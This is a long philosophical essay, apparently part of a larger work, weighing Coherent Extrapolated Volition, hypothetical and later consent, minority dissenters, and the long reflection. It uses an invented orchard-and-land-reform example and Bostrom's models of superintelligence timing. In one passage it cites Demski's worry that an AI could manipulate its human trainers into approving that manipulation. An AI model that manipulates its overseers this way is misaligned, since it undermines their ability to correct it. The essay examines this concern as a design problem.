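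One of Yudkowsky's correspondents objected that CEV could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky accepted that it could, and that building it that way would be wrong if strict libertarianism were correct. He defended the risk because a collective system could later decide to give everyone individual control, whereas a system that began with individual control could never make the opposite change. He also wrote that CEV would have "no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. This position is attractive, but it leaves little justification for the coercion. If the verdict has no authority over the teacher's opinions, CEV's defenders need some other reason why it may determine what happens to her trees.

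### The Last Judge and the veto of the past

Yudkowsky's main safeguard against a terrible result is a possible Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted on it. The judge could answer only yes or no. Yudkowsky thinks programmers may stop a CEV but not adjust it to suit themselves.

Yudkowsky saw a difficulty with this, since people might reject a good future because it was strange to them. An American from 1800 shown the America of 2000 might be horrified. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and some might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if it led to this. He asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future, but didn't reach a firm answer.

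Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, illustrates the same problem by imagining that ancient Greeks build a CEV. If they look at the result, they may reject it because nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a mistake in their design may destroy the world. Arbital suggests having one volunteer look, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects the result. The programmers would then learn only the verdict and couldn't adjust the result to their taste. Arbital also recommends against trying CEV with the first advanced AI built.

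In an invented example, 10 of 100 possible results are disasters caused by faulty design and 90 are good. A Last Judge catches 9 of the disasters but also rejects 27 good results because they shock her. She approves the other 64, one of which is a disaster, so the risk falls from 10% to about 1.6%. Three quarters of her vetoes are mistakes. That is acceptable if a veto means only that the programmers have to try again, but it is a very serious loss if there is no second chance.

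The judge's approval would not be the consent of the people she was protecting, since the teacher might never have heard of her. In the example of 1800, people had no right to forbid their descendants to marry whom they liked, but it doesn't follow that anyone had the right to impose the whole culture of 2000 on them just because their descendants would approve of it. Slavery is different, because enslaved people in 1800 had an urgent claim to freedom that didn't depend on what anyone would think 200 years later.

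The AI researcher Abram Demski proposed legitimate deliberation as an alternative to CEV, or a variation on it. In his sense of the word, Alice endorses Bob's judgement about the weather if learning that he is 70% confident of rain would make her 70% confident too. People often endorse the judgement of their future selves, who will know more, but they make exceptions for times when they will be drunk or exhausted. Demski argues that an AI needs to make exceptions too. If it endorsed every future correction from its human trainers, it might manipulate them into approving of the manipulation. He wants the AI to trust later judgements only to the extent that they come from legitimate reasoning, although he suspects that legitimacy is too complicated for a simple definition.

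On this view, how the 25 would come to agree matters as well as whether they would. It also suggests asking them now whether they trust the procedure. If the teacher agreed in advance to accept its verdict about her orchard, as people agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, R's supporters could appeal to an agreement she had actually made.

### Approval that comes afterwards

Suppose officials take the orchard anyway, and ten years later the teacher says she is glad they did. She has now actually approved, whereas before, officials could only predict that she would approve on reflection. But the taking itself may have caused her approval. In Rawls's example, someone converts two believers to each other's religion against their wishes, and they too would be sincere afterwards.

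In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the related problem of adaptive preferences, which people form, often without noticing, by adjusting their wishes to what they can have. The fox in the fable does this when he decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster suggested that we can sometimes tell adaptation from learning by seeing whether the preference reverses. A woman who moves from the country to the city may come to prefer the city. If she moves back and soon prefers the country again, she has probably just got used to each place. If she still prefers the city, she has probably learned something about it. If the trees in the teacher's orchard were still there, the community could try this by offering it back to her for two years.

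Adaptation can also explain why people refuse. A family that has worked for the same landlord for three generations may reject R because they long ago stopped letting themselves want land. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) starts from the observation that consent is extremely important but often suspicious, and the same seems true of refusal. A suspicious refusal still doesn't count as consent, but it gives reformers a reason to ask the family again once they are less dependent on the landlord.

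In his essay *Moral Luck* (1976), Bernard Williams asked whether a choice can be justified by how it turns out. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to work in the South Seas. Williams thought that only success could justify the choice, and the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. Even if he does, his success might justify the choice to him without giving his family any reason to stop reproaching him. Williams also noticed that such a choice partly shapes the point of view from which the person later judges it. Reformers who spend ten years building R will probably judge the seizure of the orchard as people whose life's work depended on it.

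In a later essay on politics, Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power it is supposed to justify produced their acceptance. If the community's schools taught only the case for R, and its offices hired only R's supporters, 95% approval after ten years would mainly show that the teaching and hiring had been effective in winning support. Approval would count for more if critics had been free to publish, organize and win elections throughout.

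In Enoch's hospital example, a patient's later approval doesn't settle whether it was right to override her refusal, even when nobody has manipulated her into approving. The Christian Scientist may be perfectly happy to have survived, because her religion forbids the transfusion but doesn't forbid surviving. Enoch still thinks treating her would have been more problematic than treating the man who fears needles.

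Some people who later approve of R will exist only because of it. Derek Parfit, who named the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), described a politician who welcomed a fall in the number of teenage pregnancies. A middle-aged man wrote angrily to *The Times* that his mother had been 14 when he was born. He said that his early years had been hard but his life was now well worth living, and asked whether the politician thought he should never have been born. The politician could still be right that girls of 14 should wait, even if the man was glad to be alive.

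The same applies to R. Whether the community adopts it or keeps its unjust institutions, most of the people living there in 300 years will owe their existence to that choice. Nearly everyone in either future could be glad of what happened, so their gladness can't help the community decide.

The teacher existed before R, so her approval is evidence that losing the orchard turned out well for her, and it allows her to forgive the officials or give up her claim to compensation. Until she does, they still owe her for the trees, even if a perfectly reliable procedure predicts that she will one day refuse the money.

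## People who would still refuse after reflection

One of the 15 settled dissenters is a carpenter whose family has tended the same 40 pear trees for five generations. He belongs to a small church that teaches that every household must care for the trees its ancestors planted. R would put his trees and the schoolteacher's orchard under the common trust, and both of them have read the proposal and said no. The schoolteacher would change her mind after idealized reflection but the carpenter would not, so R's supporters cannot appeal to his hypothetical consent, whatever hers is worth.

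A longer period of reflection might even add to the 15. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. People today agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal. Two people who became classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, could still disagree about what happiness is and which experiences contain the most of it.

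If R's supporters want to take the carpenter's trees, they need a justification that doesn't depend on his agreement. They could say that R is correct, that the procedure was fair, or that all reasonable people could accept R's terms.

### If R is simply correct

Whether the carpenter is mistaken depends partly on what makes an arrangement right. If what is right for people depends on what they themselves would want after reflection, R isn't right for him, and his neighbours would be wrong to call him mistaken. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone wants, he may be wrong, but the 85 favourable verdicts are only evidence of that, since people can converge on a false view.

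Suppose R is correct in the stronger sense. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that one person normally has authority over another if the other would act better by obeying than by working out what to do for himself. Jonathan Quong, who has developed Rawls's later political theory, thinks this principle is too broad and limits it to duties of justice. In an interview with Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he accepts that a doctor at the scene of an accident can gain authority over the bystanders, because they have a duty to help the victims and will do it better under her direction. But your aunt has no authority to make you learn chess, even if she knows you would be better off doing that than watching repeats of a sitcom.

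This seems right, and it separates two kinds of requirement in R. If some families are going hungry, the carpenter may owe them part of his crop, and officials who distribute fruit well could have authority to collect it. If R also requires everyone to eat in a common hall because people flourish that way, officials can't make him go, even if people do flourish that way. The hungry families' claim doesn't obviously extend to the trees. If a levy on the crop would feed them just as well, R's supporters need another reason for the trust to take over the orchard.

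### How CEV counts a minority

The procedure counted the carpenter's wishes along with everyone else's, and R still came out ahead. Yudkowsky's rule gives strong, clear wishes more weight than weak, muddled ones, which somewhat favors settled dissenters because their opposition has survived reflection.

A simple version of the rule adds up how much people care. If each of the 15 cares five times as much about stopping R as each of the 85 cares about having it, R wins by 85 to 75. If each cares six times as much, R loses by 90 to 85. In the first case, every dissenter loses five times as much as any supporter gains and gets nothing in return.

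Arbital gives an example in which weighing how strongly people care helps a minority. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small number of people who strongly objected could prevent it. But this protection is weakest when the majority also cares a great deal, which is when a minority is most likely to need it.

Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that, if 80% of humanity formed one coherent group and 20% another, the 80% would vote to disenfranchise the rest. When a correspondent objected that some rights shouldn't depend on a majority, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to learn what those rights were from somebody, and that programmers who wrote in their own list would be taking over the world. He expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes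 would lead to a bill of rights at the next stage.

Programmers' mistakes are a reasonable worry but a weak argument for starting with no rights. A list with three errors could still include a right not to be enslaved, and the 20% might prefer that list to a promise that the 80% will probably be kind. Programmers would also be making a choice for everyone if they left the list out.

Yudkowsky has a better argument against giving each individual complete control from the beginning. A six-month-old baby doesn't wish to become an adult human. An AI that extrapolated only what was already in the baby's mind might turn it into some sort of super-infant, and nobody else's wishes would count against this. Someone therefore has to make decisions for babies without their agreement. But that doesn't show that a majority should make such decisions for the carpenter, who is 58.

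Arbital proposes a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish and would, for example, favour a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. The AI would work out what the project's contributors would want after reflection, and let them approve or reject the collective result. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. If the contributors rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down.

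The exclusion is easy to defend because people who would ignore everyone else can hardly complain when others ignore them. But the enslaved would be safe only if the contributors cared about them. The carpenter would have no vote on either result because he isn't a contributor. The exclusion wouldn't apply to him, though, because he isn't trying to rule anybody.

### Delegates who reward cruelty

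Another way to combine people's wishes is to let them bargain. In one version of CEV, an idealized delegate represents each person, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do. To keep a narrow majority from taking everything, the delegates must bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome, although no draw takes place.

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), a post on LessWrong, shows how this could go wrong. In its example, a few fanatics sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The heretics' delegates have to treat this punishment as a real risk, so they agree to vote for a lesser one to remove that risk. The lesser punishment can still be almost unimaginably bad, as long as the AI can think of something far worse.

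In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this objection and illustrated it with rough numbers. Suppose one person in our community of 100 is a fanatic. For the other 99, a good future is worth 1 point, a future with nothing in it is worth 0, and the fanatic's plan is worth −100. If the delegates can't agree, the 99 face a 99% chance of 1 point and a 1% chance of −100, for an expected score of −0.01. They would do better to give the fanatic control of everything in return for a future worth 0. A kinder person with equally strong wishes would have got much less, because the others would not have needed to make concessions to avoid his plan.

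Yudkowsky concluded that delegates shouldn't bargain from an imaginary random draw, but they need some starting point. If failure to agree left everyone with what they now own, the owners of the large estates could demand almost any terms in return for agreeing.

Cederborg suggests that the AI ignore a preference about a particular person unless it expresses concern for her well-being or she would approve of the AI taking it into account. This would take away the fanatic's bargaining power. It would protect the carpenter less, because the people who want his pears have no particular wish about him. The AI would also still count a neighbour's wish to make him eat in the common hall for his own good, since that wish presumably expresses concern for his well-being.

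### Whether a settled dissenter is unreasonable

Rawls tried to justify political power by looking for terms that all reasonable citizens could accept. He called citizens reasonable if they are willing to offer one another fair terms of cooperation as equals and accept that conscientious people will disagree about the deepest questions. An aristocrat who thinks his tenants exist to serve him is unreasonable in this sense, however clever or well informed he is.

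In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls wrote that doctrines that reject democratic freedoms give a society the practical task of containing them "like war and disease". He said little about how to do this. Pennanen points out in *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior* that Rawls would have let governments suppress political speech only in a constitutional emergency, because suppressing it always suspends democracy at least in part.

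Quong allows governments to act earlier. He counts people as unreasonable if they reject the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation, deny that citizens are free and equal, or deny that reasonable people will disagree about how to live. A government doesn't have to justify its basic principles to such people. They keep the same general rights as everyone else, including the rights to vote and to get a fair trial. But Quong holds that these rights don't protect acts that aim to overturn fair cooperation among equals. In his example, neo-Nazis have no protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens are inferior. He thinks the state should often leave them alone anyway, because governments easily abuse the power to silence minorities.

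Pennanen collects several objections to preventive containment. Officials may not be able to tell whether a threat is real. Cass Sunstein found that people who discuss politics only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme, so excluding a group from public debate could make it more dangerous. Martha Nussbaum argues that strict definitions of reasonableness exclude members of major religions who fully respect their fellow citizens. Matt Sleat compares the unreasonable to people who want a whole cake for themselves. We can ignore their views when we decide how to divide it fairly, but that doesn't justify forcing them to accept the division.

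Sleat is right that these are separate steps, though the second isn't always hard to justify. If a man grabs the whole cake, the others may take their slices back because the slices are theirs, and his being unreasonable adds little to the justification.

Someone can reject R even after reflection and still be reasonable. The carpenter believes that hungry families must be fed, offers a third of his crop, and accepts that most of his neighbours see the matter differently. He meets all of Quong's conditions for being reasonable and still rejects the trust. Quong expects reasonable people to disagree about justice, because they can share the ideal of fair cooperation and draw different conclusions from it.

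Suppose the 15 consist of nine people who would rather tax fruit than pool the trees, four members of the carpenter's church, and two who think families without land shouldn't be allowed to vote. Only the last two are unreasonable. One of the 85 may be unreasonable too, if he supports R because he expects to run the trust and starve his enemies. If R's supporters instead defined a reasonable person as one who would accept R after reflection, they could truthfully say that all reasonable people accept R. But supporters of any other arrangement could define "reasonable" the same way, so the claim wouldn't justify anything.

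This leaves 13 reasonable people who would reject R, but R could still be legitimate. Rawls's test applies mainly to the essentials of a constitution, and reasonable people can accept a constitution under which they sometimes lose votes. If the 60 present supporters adopted the trust in a fair vote, and the other 40 could campaign to repeal it, the carpenter might have a duty to comply. But any such duty would come from the vote, which the community could have held without a report. Quong's standard is stricter. It requires every use of political power to rest on reasons that all reasonable people can accept. Feeding the hungry is such a reason, but a church's teaching about ancestral trees isn't, so the carpenter couldn't ask for a law that made everyone follow that teaching.

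### Rawls's tolerance of decent peoples

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls does not require every country to adopt his own ideal. His example of a decent but non-liberal society is an imaginary Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices. It tolerates other religions, and its officials have to give dissenters a respectful answer. Rawls thinks liberal democracy is better, but he says liberal countries may not use force or sanctions to change Kazanistan. He even advises liberal governments against offering it subsidies to become more liberal.

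The risk of misjudging a foreign country is only part of Rawls's reason. He also thinks it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life, and that contempt from abroad causes lasting bitterness. And he thinks that if liberal institutions really are better, a decent people is more likely to adopt them when others treat it with respect.

Cosmopolitans, who believe that justice is owed to individuals wherever they live, object that this respects countries rather than the individuals in them. A Christian in Kazanistan can never become its head of government, and foreigners' respect for her country does little to help her. Rawls replies that this objection assumes that only liberal societies are acceptable, as he did to the idea of a worldwide original position. Maffettone, in *Toleration, decency and self-determination in The Law of Peoples*, defends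 him by distinguishing between state power that limits differences and state power that oppresses people. On this view, Kazanistan could restrict who holds office without oppressing anyone.

The reply is better as an argument against sanctions than as an answer to the Christian's complaint. Rawls can admit that her country treats her unjustly and still deny that foreigners may coerce it. For the same reason, the 85 could believe that the carpenter's church is mistaken and still leave it alone, as long as it respects its members' rights and lets them argue. But unlike Kazanistan, the church doesn't have its own territory. Its trees stand among everyone else's, and some people nearby are hungry.

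### What the majority could offer

The strongest protection would be a veto, which would let any one of the 15 block R. But the other 85 would have to keep institutions that drive five people from their homes every year, and the two dissenters who want to take away landless families' votes would have as much power as the carpenter. The owners of the large estates would have used a veto to stop land reform. A veto is easier to defend when it covers only a person's own life, such as where he eats and what he worships.

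The community could instead guarantee everyone a minimum, such as a home, enough to live on, a vote and freedom of religion. This would cost the majority money and might also cause delay. The list could still leave out what a minority cares about most. A pension wouldn't replace the trees that the carpenter believes he has a duty to tend. Forethought points out that a majority could ban things it doesn't value much but a minority values highly. To prevent this, the guarantee would have to include some freedom to do things that the majority sees no point in.

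If the carpenter can't accept R, he could leave. Majorities may like to suggest this because they would lose little beyond his work and the money for his moving expenses. But he would have to give up his 40 mature pear trees. A right to leave is also worth little to someone old, poor or unwelcome elsewhere, and nothing if R covers the whole world.

A separate territory would let the dissenters stay. Suppose the four church members own 120 of the community's 1,000 fruit trees. If they keep their trees and all the fruit, the trust loses 12% of the harvest, or 8% if they hand over a third of their crop, as the carpenter has offered. That seems a small loss to accept to avoid forcing four people to abandon a religious duty, as long as the remaining fruit is enough for the hungry families. If it isn't, the church would have to give up more. The community would also soon run out of trees if every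 household asked for the same terms.

The carpenter's offer is a small example of what Forethought calls moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. The trust mainly wants fruit, and the church wants to look after particular trees. In Forethought's much larger example, most people want a pleasant future of a familiar kind, and a minority wants as much well-being as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

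Trade works less well between people who want the same thing. Two churches that claimed the same grove for different gods would have less to offer each other than either would have to offer the trust. Forethought expects similar trouble between groups that want more resources however much they already have. A group could also threaten to destroy what another group values and demand payment for not doing it. The essay suggests that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, because carrying out just a few could ruin much of an otherwise good future.

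The outcome of a trade also depends on what happens if the two sides fail to agree. If the trust may seize the trees, the carpenter has nothing to sell, and his neighbours don't need to accept a third of his crop when they can take all of it. So trade can't replace rights, because the community has to decide what he may keep before he can bargain over the rest.

None of these arrangements settles what happens to a girl born into the church five years later. The procedure predicted the verdicts of the 100 people then alive, so nobody knows what she would choose after reflection. Her parents may have a good claim to live by their own beliefs, but she hasn't accepted them. Quong thinks a reclusive group such as the Amish doesn't threaten a liberal society, but he thinks the state may still have grounds to intervene if the group's schooling damages children's ability to understand and act on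 justice. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because the Court hadn't asked most of the children what they wanted.

The community could let the church raise her in its faith but require her to attend a school that teaches her how other people live. It could also give her enough money at 18 to set up a home elsewhere. The majority would pay for both. The parents would run the risk that she and most of the other children would leave, and that nobody would be left to tend the trees in sixty years. They could fairly object if the trust bribed the children to go. But they couldn't demand that she stay to keep the church alive, and R's supporters would have to let their own children join it.

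## A long period of reflection judged as a transition

A true report about R describes the conclusion of thinking that nobody has done. The community could do that thinking itself, which would let the 25 present dissenters change their own minds, the carpenter try to change other people's, and children born in the meantime join in. But this would take time, and everyone has to live under some set of institutions until it is finished.

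### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. A long reflection is a secure period in which humanity settles its values before making irreversible choices. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord makes it the second of three phases. Humanity would first reach existential security, which he describes in *What is existential security* as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". An existential risk is a risk of extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity would then reflect, and only afterwards take steps such as redesigning human biology.

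Ord suggested that the long reflection might take centuries. According to the excerpts in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill suggested 10,000 years in one 2018 interview and perhaps a million in another. He compared the reflection to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of its life as seven hours is of an eighty-year human life.

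MacAskill also thought it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted them to offer arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people made the judgements themselves or handed that task to the AI systems only gradually. The long reflection is therefore partly an alternative to acting on an ideal that AI has worked out.

In January 2026 MacAskill put forward a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". The long reflection is one version of it. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and heads for it, and with protopianism, which solves the most urgent problems one at a time. If travellers were lost in the wilderness, utopianism would be like guessing the way home, protopianism like dealing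 with whatever they were running out of, and viatopia like climbing to higher ground to look around. He thinks that solving problems one by one gives too little guidance on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. For example, people must decide whether to hurry toward it for new cures or slow down for safety.

His provisional list starts with conditions that would help a society whatever its aim: material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help it choose well. A wide variety of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win out over time. Decisions should give people as much as possible of what they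 value, and the arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

In a footnote to *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. This is a weaker standard than "on track" suggests. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify. But MacAskill also defines an outcome as a society's whole history, so a wrong committed on the way to a good society is part of what people are judging. Someone who thinks that a dictator's seizure of power spoils everything he builds afterwards can count that against the outcome.

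David Mathers objects in a comment that if we are bad at describing utopia, we may be just as bad at describing viatopia. This seems too pessimistic for some of the conditions, since avoiding war helps with almost any goal. The objection is stronger when the conditions conflict. Keeping the risk of catastrophe very low might take a powerful central authority, which could also close off futures it disliked.

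### Whether anyone could prevent irreversible change

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection would require just such an authority. Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, points out that many small choices in the same direction can add up within a few decades to a change that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, whole regions came to depend on the car because millions of people chose where to live and work and governments built roads for them, though nobody decided on the overall result. To prevent changes like this for centuries, someone would have to supervise a great many ordinary decisions. Hanson thinks this would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would deserve to be called world government.

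He also expects such a regime to change what people want. Those who grew up in a static world of discussion might come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

Hanson quotes an earlier critic, Felix Stocker, who doubted that humanity could even reach the starting point of a long reflection. Stocker thought this would probably require a global government or a single dominant power, and authoritarian institutions to stop people from pursuing their own interests. EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes that removing nearly all existential risk would itself require large, irreversible decisions about the matters people were supposed to reflect on, such as global governance and space settlement.

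Stopping change might also damage the reflection. People learn about values partly by living differently. Someone in 1850 who doubted that women could be doctors would have learned more from being treated by one than from another century of debate. Practical work also exposes bad reasoning, as when a badly designed bridge falls down. Without that kind of test, people can accept a bad argument about the good life for generations because they find it flattering. And people who have never faced an urgent injustice might come to care less about injustice.

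Defenders can reply that they don't want to stop all change. Ord was concerned with bold actions that could lock in large parts of the future, and he hoped to reach security with the fewest possible binding international rules. On this view, people could go on building suburbs, founding new kinds of communities and moving between them. MacAskill mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities try out their own ideals and anyone may leave. That would answer much of the worry about learning, but only part of Hanson's objection, because whether a change is irreversible usually depends on how hard it would be to undo, and somebody would have to decide how hard is too hard.

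A more convincing reply is to make the reflection less demanding. MacAskill now says that superintelligence could do so much thinking that reflection might not take long in calendar time. In an interview published in April 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he also proposed what he calls lock-out, a decision that keeps other decisions open. His example is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives a reason to control activity within the solar system too, since a country or company that grabbed unowned resources there might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Inspectors could enforce such rules by watching a few launch sites, without supervising the places where people live.

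Rules about AI are harder to enforce, and become more so the longer they last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades. It reports that, historically, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued and chips stayed the same, a dangerous system that now takes 100,000 chips to train would take about 400 after five years and two after ten. Inspectors could start by monitoring large data centres, but would eventually have to search people's garages. The proposal therefore also restricts research, to stop training methods from improving. A five-year pause would need less restriction of research but, according to the proposal, might not be long enough.

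### What waiting costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. A long reflection could fail to prevent some of those deaths, and the number depends on what it postpones. MacAskill originally imagined it beginning after technology had advanced far beyond its present state. A ban on leaving the solar system wouldn't keep anyone from a cancer drug, but a pause before superintelligence might.

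Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates this loss for people who are already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so they would live about another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability x of killing everybody at once, their average remaining life would be 1,400 × (1 − x) years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%.

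This compares launching now with never launching. In his next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, but some of them die in the meantime. The delay that gives the longest average remaining life is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the continuous rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best delay is zero. For nine combinations, the formula gives these delays in years:

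| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 |

Waiting is pointless if the risk hardly falls, and a short wait is enough if it falls fast. None of these delays comes close to a century, and they still leave a good deal of danger. In the middle case, people would wait 9.4 years and then launch with a 19% chance of killing everyone.

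Bostrom tries many other assumptions, including that people care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and still mostly finds that short delays are best. Progress in ordinary medicine is an important exception, because it reduces what people risk by waiting. If people were confident that other treatments would soon slow ageing by 90%, they might do better to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, since most of them would live to see it.

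The statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. But a heart patient can decide whether to accept the risk of surgery, while a launch would impose its risk on everyone, including people who have refused it. Raising average life expectancy doesn't mean that those people have consented.

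His calculation also gives no weight to people who might live later. If we count them equally and the future could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would use up 1/100,000 of it. The delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a permanent mistake by more than 1 in 100,000. But this reasoning has the opposite fault, because it counts the death of a woman waiting for a cure as only a tiny loss of time.

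Both calculations support a delay of a few years if it greatly reduces the risk of killing everyone, because that is good for most people now alive and for those who come later. Only the second calculation supports waiting for centuries, and I don't think it can justify asking people to die of curable diseases in the meantime. A long reflection would be much easier to defend if medicine could keep advancing during it.

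Even a short delay is harder on some people than on others. Most 90-year-olds, for example, cannot expect to live through a delay of ten years. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would usually shorten the delay. Healthy people in rich countries can wait most easily, and they are likely to have the most influence over the decision.

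### Whether it is permissible, possible and effective

Rawls tests a step by asking whether it is morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. The results differ between versions of the proposal.

A ban on interstellar settlement until 2100 is fairly easy to justify, since it takes almost nothing from anyone now alive. A short pause before launching a dangerous AI imposes real losses, but the launch would put everyone at risk of death, so those who want to launch have more to justify than those who want to wait. Rawls's standard would rule out centuries of supervision over ordinary life. He allows restrictions on basic liberties only to prepare for a time when people can exercise them, and most people living under the supervision would never see that time.

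Whether a long reflection is politically possible depends heavily on how long the agreement must last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Critics reply that each country would have an incentive to break a moratorium even if all would be better off keeping it. In the paper's model of great-power rivalry, joining a moratorium isn't necessarily against a country's interests. But the agreement would also have to suit later governments. If each 25-year generation has a 99% chance of keeping it, the agreement has a 96% chance of lasting a century and less than a 2% chance of lasting 10,000 years.

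How well a pause works depends partly on when it happens. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a very capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He would move quickly up to that point and then pause for months or a few years. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also finds advantages in a later pause, since stronger models can make safety research more productive and the findings have less time to go out of date. In one of its examples, a developer with a 12-month lead uses all of it to pause and moves its research computing to safety, which makes safety knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual.

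MacAskill also favours slowing down when AI begins to automate AI research. He thinks banning new training runs now could backfire, because less scrupulous developers would catch up with the leaders while everyone stockpiled chips. If someone then broke the ban, progress could be faster than before. Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause might drive the work into secret or military projects. These risks are good reasons to prepare for a pause before it is needed, for instance by tracking who owns how many chips.

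A long reflection also has to improve the decision that follows it. In 2018 MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with a great deal of time would converge on the correct view, if there was one. By 2026 he was uncertain whether large parts of humanity would converge or all eight billion people would end up with different views. He thought the most likely failure was that people would accept an argument and then not act on it, as many do with arguments for vegetarianism. He now puts more hope in compromise. If he is right, 10,000 years of discussion may be a poor use of time, because people can start bargaining long before they agree.

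### Who governs, and until when

If one country or company controlled superintelligence during the reflection, everyone else could reflect only with its permission. Forethought warns that even a democracy could become autocratic once its government no longer needed people as workers or soldiers. Some people worried about existential risk would still prefer a single powerful authority, because every additional actor might cause a disaster. MacAskill disagrees because he thinks any one ruler would probably have mistaken values and, with nobody to answer to, little reason to correct them.

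If governments are going to build superintelligence, he would rather a coalition of democracies did it than the United States alone. Suppose each of five members has a 20% chance of becoming a dictatorship. If these chances are independent, there is only about a 1 in 3,000 chance that all five will, but a 67% chance that at least one will. The coalition therefore needs rules that a rogue member can't override. The chances are probably not independent, since the same technology would tempt all five governments. Most of the world's people would also live outside the coalition, under the protection of governments they couldn't vote out.

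These powers also need a way to end. A government that postpones an election until it has disarmed the militias has set a condition that other people can check, but nobody can check whether humanity has finished working out what is valuable. Stocker asked why people who could sustain 10,000 years of philosophy would ever want to stop. Bostrom describes a more ordinary way a pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few more decades, then hand the decision to successors who feel the same.

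It is easier to check whether a date has passed than whether people have become wise. Forethought's collection *Better Futures* lists "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. The rule for what happens on the date also matters. Suppose the community of 100 bans irreversible changes. If lifting the ban takes 80 votes, any 21 people can keep it for ever, whereas if renewing it every twenty years takes 80 votes, any 21 can end it. For broad powers over daily life, the second rule seems safer, because the people who hold such powers will usually find reasons to keep them. A narrow ban on something like launching settlers could reasonably be harder to lift, since keeping it sacrifices little and the effects of lifting it by mistake might last for ever.

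Some pauses end by themselves, as when a leading AI developer uses its lead for extra safety work until a competitor catches up. Bostrom likes this kind of pause because it creates no new authority, but he notes that such leads are now only a few months long.

### People who do not want to reflect

The carpenter has already reached a conclusion that he would still hold after idealized reflection. Others may have thought about the question much less but be just as unwilling to reopen it. MacAskill observes that some religious believers would regard seriously considering the alternatives as a danger to their faith, or as wrong in itself.

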